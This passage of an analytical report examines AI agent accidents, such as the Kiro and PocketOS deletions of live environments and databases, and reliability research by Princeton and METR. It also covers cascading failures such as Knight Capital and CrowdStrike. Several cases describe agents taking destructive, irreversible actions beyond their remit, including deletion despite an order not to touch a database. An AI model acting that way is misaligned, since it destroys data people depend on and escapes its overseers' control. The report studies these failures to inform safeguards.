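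Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The interruption affected only one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also told journalists that AI's involvement was a coincidence, that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

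The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests, because Amazon does not dispute in its statements that Kiro deleted the environment. Bad access controls explain how the agent was able to delete it but not why it tried, and a full account of the incident needs both explanations. AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that the company thought the missing check mattered.

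The Kiro deletion was probably an accident, though this is less certain than for PocketOS. Nobody has published the task the engineers set or the steps the agent took before the deletion. If an engineer saw the plan and approved it, much of the error was the engineer's. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and there isn't enough public detail to judge the claim.

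A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a report that an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

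If Amazon's account is right, a person acted on the agent's error, as someone might act on a chatbot's bad advice. Amazon has not said which incident this was, so outsiders can't tell whether an outdated wiki page contributed to the six-hour outage or to a minor incident.

### The television season

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the whole second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its planned premiere on 22 November. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and that the season would move to 2027. English-language outlets soon picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

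That article also included TV4's denial, well below the headline. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said it was unclear what had happened and that the big problem was a failed backup. TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor". Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the investigation found human error and no AI involvement. The raw footage survived, so the editors could edit the season again.

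This case does not belong in a list of agent accidents unless better evidence appears. A named official citing an investigation is better evidence than anonymous sources, and nobody has produced a log or a description of what the agent was supposed to be doing. Still, TV4 has not published its investigation, and "the human factor" could in principle describe a person who gave an agent too much access. The story's popularity shows that people were evidently ready to believe an agent was responsible, so they may have accepted other cases on the list too easily.

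### Outages and a school strike

Two much larger events in 2026 also involved AI, but it is hard to say what part AI played in the harm.

Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, several American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Some of the outages did have a connection to AI, however. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to patch those flaws before attackers can use them. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reported that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the NSA and the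 banks. Bank of America alone had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors patching flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed.

On this account, the AI may have worked correctly. It found real flaws, and people under pressure installed fixes without enough testing. The case would then fail the third condition for an accident, because no agent made an error. But Forlini notes that nobody knows what output the AI tools gave the people who approved the patches. If a tool recommended a fix but missed another system that depended on the old code, an AI error was part of the cause.

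The other event was a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

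Minab does not fit easily into the definition of an agent accident. A system that proposes targets for people to approve is not acting on its own, and the first condition is hard to apply to a weapon, since somebody intended to destroy whatever they thought was there. The AI may still have contributed. If the system presented old information as current and the people approving strikes had only seconds to look at it, their approval may have been a weak safeguard, but outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

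### What the record can show

The largest loss that public evidence reliably links to an agent's error is probably the one at PocketOS. The small company went about three days without its current database, and it and its customers spent a weekend on emergency work. Nobody has published a figure for the cost, and the data was recovered. Kiro's reported outage was at a far bigger company, but it affected only one billing tool in one region. None of these cases involved an injury. Crane's post mentions a $57,000 loss from another agent's deletion, but gives too little detail to confirm it. No well-documented agent accident has come close to the scale of harm that catastrophic-risk laws are meant to address.

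This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the record depends on who chooses to speak publicly. Crane and Lemkin ran their own projects, so they could post freely, and both had a reason to put public pressure on a supplier. A bank or hospital that lost data in the same way would have lawyers and worried customers to consider, and often no duty to tell the public. That probably explains why small firms and individual programmers dominate the record. A good quotation also helps a story spread. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware put the agent's apology in the headline of its story about a law professor's lost lecture notes, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

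Public incident databases have these problems and others. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that turns news coverage into incident entries, with summaries written by an AI system. One entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, reports significant data loss but omits the recovery. It also files the incident under real estate, presumably because PocketOS's customers are rental businesses. Another, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes outages on Amazon's shopping site to AI-generated code and says AWS was also affected. Amazon denies both claims. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Using these entries to measure harm from agents would mean counting early news reports, including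 incorrect ones.

The number of entries doesn't measure the number of accidents either. The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported. If one bug deleted a hundred people's home folders, the database could show a single incident.

Even a perfect list of accidents would not give an accident rate without a count of the tasks that agents complete. Fifty serious deletions in a year would be alarming if agents had done 100,000 comparable tasks, a rate of one in 2,000. If they had done a billion, the rate would be one in 20 million, and human administrators might well do worse. Developers and software suppliers may have usable counts, but there is no public total of tasks.

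The available surveys are too poor to solve this problem. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, the company behind the survey, sells debugging software and so benefits from alarming answers. The question also covers far more than agent accidents. It would count an ordinary bug in code that an AI tool wrote and an engineer approved, or a five-minute outage that no customer noticed. Large software companies had many production incidents before AI, so the survey would need a comparison with earlier years to show that the tools had made things worse.

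The individual cases are better evidence of how accidents happen than of how often they happen. They show that a capable agent doing routine work can destroy live data in seconds, and that a delay or a separate backup can determine whether the loss is permanent. They don't show how well such safeguards work in general, because news outlets rarely report cases where a permission limit stops an agent from deleting a live database.

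## How agents err and how their reliability is measured

Researchers can measure how often an agent fails by giving it the same tasks repeatedly and counting the failures, whereas nobody can work out a failure rate from news reports. These tests show that agents go wrong in a few recurring ways, and that a model can solve many more tasks than its predecessor without being much more reliable.

### Recurring causes of error

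Many accidents start when an agent misunderstands its environment. The PocketOS agent apparently mistook a live storage volume for part of the test copy, and given that mistake, deleting the volume was fairly reasonable. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes files people are still using because the files match the word "old". An employee might avoid that mistake by remembering what a colleague said about the files last week, but the agent has only its prompt and whatever it looks up.

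The same agent can also behave differently when it repeats the same task. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and developers can turn off most of this randomness with a setting called temperature. Some variation remains because how a server groups its calculations depends on how busy it is, and the grouping affects how results are rounded. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, which then influences everything after it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an airline's agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, under the same policy.

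Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, an AI travel agent books the right flight when a customer asks to leave on "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM".

An agent may also fail to notice that it is unsure. This makes every other kind of error more dangerous, because an agent that noticed could stop and ask, and might also catch some of its own invented facts or mistakes with tools. Bengio and colleagues list both among agents' reliability problems, and wrote in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

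### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 100 steps, and a single wrong step ruins it. If the steps are independent of each other, the chance of finishing correctly is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that is nearly always right at each step would therefore fail almost two tasks in three. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 90% of them. To finish 99% of tasks, it could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

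Real agents usually do better than this because they can correct many of their errors. If the agent corrects half its errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.5% per step and the chance of success rises to about 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance is about 90%. A coding agent can often correct its errors because faulty code makes a test fail, and the agent then tries again.

Checking is much less useful when a mistake looks like success. The payroll agent's delete command returned a success message, so nothing indicated that a repair was needed. The check also has to come before any irreversible step. A model that checks its own work may misread the same date in the same way and approve the deletion again.

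The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Suppose an agent runs 100-step tasks, and in one run out of 100 it connects to the wrong database at the start and gets every later step wrong. In the other 99 runs it makes no errors. It is still right on 99% of its steps, but it finishes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%, and the one failed run contains 100 wrong actions instead of one. The 37% figure helps show why long tasks are hard, but it does not reliably predict how often a particular agent will fail.

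### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most tests of agents report only the average success rate. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University devised twelve metrics to measure what that average leaves out. The metrics cover four dimensions of reliability borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
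| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users word the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate on average, whether it is higher for tasks the agent gets right, and a combined score for both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent helps a simulated airline customer who wants a refund or a different flight. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

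Each model attempted each task five times. In further rounds, the team reworded the instructions to include typos and abbreviations like those of real users, made some tool calls fail, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used an older AI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether agents broke rules, and acknowledge that it has reliability problems too.

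The formula for consistent outcomes is simple. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its score is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The formula uses the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. It divides the variance by 0.25 and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

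| Success rate per attempt | Consistency | Chance of at least one success in five | Chance of five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 99% | 0.96 | almost 100% | 95% |

Testing whether an agent succeeds at least once in five attempts is sensible when someone can discard the failures. A programmer, for example, might ask for five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. An airline can't do this with refunds, because each decision affects a real customer. An agent with a 90% success rate has about a 41% chance of getting at least one of five refund requests wrong, even though it would almost always give the programmer at least one working function in five attempts.

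An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. The score is also imprecise because it's based on only five attempts. An agent that truly succeeds half the time would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because four or five attempts sometimes turn out the same way by luck. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to any task on which the five attempts had mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's online dashboard, and the final paper uses the corrected formula.

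### What the 15 models showed

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where an agent has many more ways to go wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The size of the overall gains depends partly on how one reads the scale. The dashboard lists accuracies from 17% to 80% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability scores span only 0.18, but the best model falls short of a perfect score by less than half as much as the worst. Most models were already almost perfectly robust to failed tools, so they could hardly improve there. The overall score also gives some credit for failing consistently. The least accurate model scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, presumably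 because it failed so regularly.

The separate metrics are more informative. Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between attempts. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to review or undo.

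Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but some did markedly worse when a user only rephrased the request. Rephrasing lowered performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An agent handling a refund request has only a few sensible actions to choose from, however the customer words it, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead it to run an entirely different search.

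Recent models clearly improved in two respects. They are better calibrated, so they are right closer to 80% of the time when their stated confidence is 80%, and they break fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and serious violations were rare.

An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. For that, it must be more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination. On GAIA, it had not noticeably improved and was worse in some of the newest models.

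The most accurate model on the dashboard, at 80%, scored only 0.54 for discrimination. This means that, between a task it got right and a task it got wrong, it would be more confident about the one it got right only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. This weakens one of the barriers that the six cyber agencies recommend, under which an agent stops and refers the matter to a person when it is uncertain, because the agent may be just as confident about the wrong database as about the right one.

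### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness but leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues explain that serious violations are rare by nature, so an average would hide them. An agent that behaved safely on 99% of its tasks and caused catastrophic harm on the other 1% would have an excellent average. The researchers therefore treat any decline in safety as a problem that good scores elsewhere cannot offset.

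Their separate safety score only partly avoids this difficulty. It is:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for the worst. An agent that commits a low-level violation on 4% of its tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits the worst kind on 1% of its tasks. The dashboard also shows the two components separately, and anyone choosing an agent should look at those. Even then, the worst violation counts as only four times as bad as a low-level one on the severity scale.

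The tests are also too few to reliably detect rare failures. Each model attempts 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 ordinary runs, so a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks would probably never appear. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion before release. That may be right, but the testers would have had to give the agent a database it could delete and an order not to touch it, a test that is much easier to think of after the event.

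### Evidence from autumn 2026

In late November 2026, the dashboard still had no models released after May. The best evidence on the autumn models comes from groups that measure something slightly different from the dashboard.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

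In November, Epoch added two newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. The models often relied on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work. These habits are more directly relevant to accidents than the scores are, because a disappointing chart does little harm, but an agent that accepts its own work too readily is unlikely to catch its mistakes.

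The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. The rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 30 of these questions wrongly and declines to answer the other 70, its rate is 30%.

A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows more, since a model could reach 0% by never answering. The rate also covers only questions about facts, so an agent that declines to guess the date of a battle might still assume that nobody needs an old folder.

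Experienced users' impressions are useful evidence of how a model feels to work with, but one person's use over a short period would probably not reveal an error that occurs once in several thousand tasks. Some of these users think the problem of simple errors is mostly over. Mollick (2026), for example, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* after using Fable 5.2 before its launch that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

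### Will better models stop making mistakes?

Mollick's impression fits a common objection to studying reliability, which is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, because an agent that always succeeds has no failures to vary or predict, but they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder ones. If two imperfect models are equally accurate, but one always fails on the same known tasks while the other may fail on any task, a company can use the first much more safely.

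However, good evidence supports the objection, and the best comes from METR. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This explanation is plausible because an agent that couldn't recover from errors would seldom finish a task with hundreds of steps.

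METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

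But a 50% success rate is far too low for an agent with access to a live database, and the task lengths shrink quickly at higher success rates. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took these figures from METR's report on the model.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but its method allows a rough illustration. It fits a curve on which shortening a task by a given proportion always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, so making a task about 5.5 times shorter improves the odds from even to 4 to 1. Shortening it by the same proportion twice more, to about five minutes and then about 50 seconds, improves the odds to 16 to 1 and then 64 to 1. They reach 99 to 1, a 99% success rate, at about half a minute. If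 a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours had a curve of the same shape, its 80% horizon would be about seven hours and its 99% horizon about nine minutes.

Those last figures are not measurements. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so the true curve is not that regular. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

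*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could move the published horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the rapid growth is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If METR is right, the tasks that an agent can do with 99% reliability are also getting longer very quickly, which is a serious point in favour of the objection.

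METR's main tasks are self-contained software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. An agent working for a company often has to make judgements that no test can check, such as whether anybody still needs a folder. METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Developers can train models effectively where a computer can check the answer, so errors of judgement may well decline more slowly than errors in code.

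A success rate also doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A failed task in METR's tests counts as one failure whether the agent stopped halfway or wiped the disk.

It seems very likely that better models will make fewer mistakes on any given task. Whether there will be fewer accidents is a separate matter, because that depends on how many tasks people give to agents:

number of accidents = number of tasks × accidents per task

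Agents can cause more total harm even as they become more reliable. Suppose agents do a million tasks in a year and cause a serious accident in one of every 10,000, which makes 100 accidents. Two years later, better models have cut the rate to one in 100,000, but companies now use agents for 50 million tasks, so there are 500 accidents. If companies have also come to trust agents with more valuable systems, so that the average accident costs $50,000 instead of $10,000, the total loss grows from $1 million to $25 million.

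These figures are invented, and agents could improve faster than their use grows. Many of the extra tasks would also replace work in which people made mistakes, so 500 agent accidents could still be fewer than the human accidents they replaced. But the two trends are connected, because companies will give agents more work and wider permissions as the agents improve. Rabanser and colleagues note that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough when a person checks the agent's work, but not when the agent acts alone. A company that removes the human reviewer when the success rate reaches 99% could easily let more errors reach its live systems than it did at 90%, when someone was checking the agent's work.

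## How a small error could become a disaster

No agent accident on the public record has come close to being a disaster, which would mean something like 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, roughly where some frontier AI laws draw the line. The argument that an agent's error could do that much harm has four premises:

1. Agents will hold authority over important systems.
2. In some of those systems, a failure spreads faster than people can step in.
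3. Agents will sometimes make errors there.
4. People will sometimes be too slow to contain the result.

If all four are true, a single error could cause mass harm without a malicious user or a scheming model.

The third premise is hard to dispute, since agents still fail a good share of realistic tasks. The obvious objection is that nearly all errors are harmless. For example, an agent that misfiles an invoice at a power company does not endanger the grid. The argument holds only if agents make errors where they can cause serious harm, so it depends heavily on the first premise.

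Agents already work in critical infrastructure, according to six cyber agencies, but at Duke Energy engineers still make the decisions. A power company would need a very good reason to let an agent open circuit breakers by itself. But companies tend to relax rules that keep decisions with people as a tool proves useful, and they may hand over more authority than they realise, because a job that looks modest can give an agent control over a great deal.

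### Charles Perrow and his critics

The second premise draws most on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at Three Mile Island. He sorted systems by complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot quickly see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly with little slack, so a failure spreads before people can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because lecturers can still teach if the timetable software fails. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

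Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, a few small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for, so major accidents are nearly unavoidable if the system runs long enough. He called such accidents "normal" for this reason, not because they happen often. Extra safety devices help less than one might expect, because each is another part that can fail or give misleading information.

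A Google data centre in London had a failure of this kind in October 2026, apparently with no agent involved. Lorin Hochstein, who blogs about software failures, described it in *Quick thoughts on the GCP europe-west2-b outage*. Engineers had disconnected one of the site's two power feeds for maintenance when an unrelated cable fault cut the other. The emergency generators failed to start because the sensors showed good voltage, and the batteries ran down. Each of these problems alone would probably have done no harm.

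Some researchers expect AI to make more systems complex and tightly coupled. Hovy, of Bocconi University in Milan, applies Perrow's framework to AI and expects different algorithms to interact directly more often, forming tightly coupled systems. Brush, a Google engineer, says in the talk *Taming the Unpredictable* (2026) that the growing volume of AI-written code will make systems harder for anyone to understand fully.

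The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and the crews of American aircraft carriers. These organisations train constantly, keep spare staff as well as spare equipment, and study near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem can take charge, whatever their rank. If the Berkeley group is right, the accident rate depends heavily on how people run a system, not only on its design.

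In response, Perrow's supporters could point to a 1993 history of safety in the American nuclear forces by the political scientist Scott Sagan. The forces looked like a model of careful organisation, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. But Perrow's claim is hard to refute, because a system that has never had a major accident may just not have run for long enough.

The Berkeley research is more useful for agents because a deployer can act on it, but it sets a high standard. An aircraft carrier depends on experienced crew who know the equipment and each other very well, and companies often use agents so that they need fewer such people.

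### Four failures without AI agents

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. In August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician missed one server. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but the technician updated only seven, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Knight had also moved the function that counted completed trades, so Power Peg no longer stopped once an order was filled. On the morning of 1 August, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight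 was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account that was filling up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

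The effects outside Knight were limited. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them, so some investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones. Knight had no automatic control to stop its orders, so the disruption continued until the firm stopped sending them itself.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 spread much further. According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), markets were already unsettled that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 futures contracts linked to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

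High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them again, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Some shares traded at least 60% above or below their prices minutes earlier. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange halted futures trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and most were back to sensible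 levels by 3:08 p.m.

The flash crash is weaker evidence than it looks that one error can cause a disaster. The fund's program ran as its owners had set it, even if the setting was unwise. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-speed traders made the fall worse but did not cause it. On a calmer day, the same sale might have caused little trouble.

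The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 built up slowly and then spread very fast. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed at about 2:14 p.m. Nobody there realised this for more than an hour, although the company's IT staff knew of the computer problems and were working on them. The regional coordinator should have given a warning, but its own monitoring tool was not working because an analyst had turned off the automatic trigger while fixing a fault, then gone to lunch after forgetting to turn it back on.

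Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's power lines were touching overgrown trees and shutting down, which put more load on the remaining lines. Just before 4:06 p.m. a major line shut down, and within seven minutes the blackout had spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The devices that protect power lines could not distinguish a real fault from a surge caused by other lines shutting down, so each shutdown set off more. The blackout affected about 50 million people, and some had no power for four days.

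The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started. This one stopped because the surges weakened with distance, areas with denser networks absorbed them, and the blacked-out region eventually separated from the rest of the eastern grid. The Task Force estimated the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

The blackout also killed people, mostly indirectly. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* cites a study that found about 90 more deaths than expected in New York City, and suggests that stopped lifts and slower ambulances may have contributed. Such deaths are hard to count. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, Spain confirmed seven deaths, while *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimates 160 more across the affected area. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance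 during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimates 147 excess deaths in Spain, but with a range from 35 fewer than expected to 330 more. There may therefore have been no excess overall, although the increase among people aged 65 to 84 was clearer.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began with one small file. CrowdStrike's security software runs in the core of Windows, and the company often sends it new files describing how attackers behave. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in the twenty-first field, so the tests never exposed the mismatch. When the company released the first file that checked that field, on 19 July, the software tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

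CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, judging by the timestamps in its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). By then the file had affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again.

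Hospitals and large companies relied on some of the affected machines. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found service disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, though most of the affected services recovered within six hours. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

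The damage in this case was so wide because every CrowdStrike customer could receive the same file at once, not because anything spread from one computer to another. The company now releases such files in stages, and describes them as configuration data, not code. An agent that wrote and published them could disrupt hospitals and airlines in many countries, even if its deployer thought of it as a drafting assistant.

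| Event | Speed | What stopped it | Over $1 billion? | Over 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 13 minutes | Five-second automatic pause | Only on paper, and briefly | No |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders | No | No |
| Blackout, 2003 | Nearly two hours unnoticed, then seven minutes | Distance, denser networks, separation of the grid | Yes | Yes, on estimates of excess deaths |
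| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 78 minutes | Withdrawal of the file, then repairs | Yes | No known total |

These cases partly support the fourth premise. Nobody could have intervened during the last seven minutes of the blackout, but FirstEnergy had nearly two hours before that, and Knight had 45 minutes. The bigger problem at both companies was that staff did not understand what was happening. An agent might have done better. It could have read all 97 of Knight's emails before the market opened, and it might have noticed that FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped. This is a serious argument for using agents in such places, and any estimate of the harm they might do should also count the disasters they might prevent.

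### What agents would add

One new danger is that many copies of the same model could fail together. Suppose 100 companies each have an agent that handles one alert a day and misreads 1% of alerts. If the agents' errors are independent, about one company has a problem each day, and the chance that ten or more have one on the same day is less than one in ten million. Now suppose the agents all run on the same model, see the same alerts, and misread the same 1%. Nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and all 100 companies fail at once on the other day. The average number of errors is the same, but the second pattern is much more like CrowdStrike's outage.

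Real agents fall between these extremes because they have different instructions and see different data. Still, nearly all of the thirty products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed relied on three families of models. A developer that updates a model for every customer on the same day takes a risk similar to CrowdStrike's. It could reduce that risk in the same way, by releasing the update in stages.

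Agents also act quickly. This is a new danger mainly where an agent replaces a person, because a person's slowness gave colleagues time to notice a mistake. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to object. Speed adds less danger in trading, where ordinary programs are already much faster than any agent that has to reason in text. Knight made 4 million bad trades without AI.

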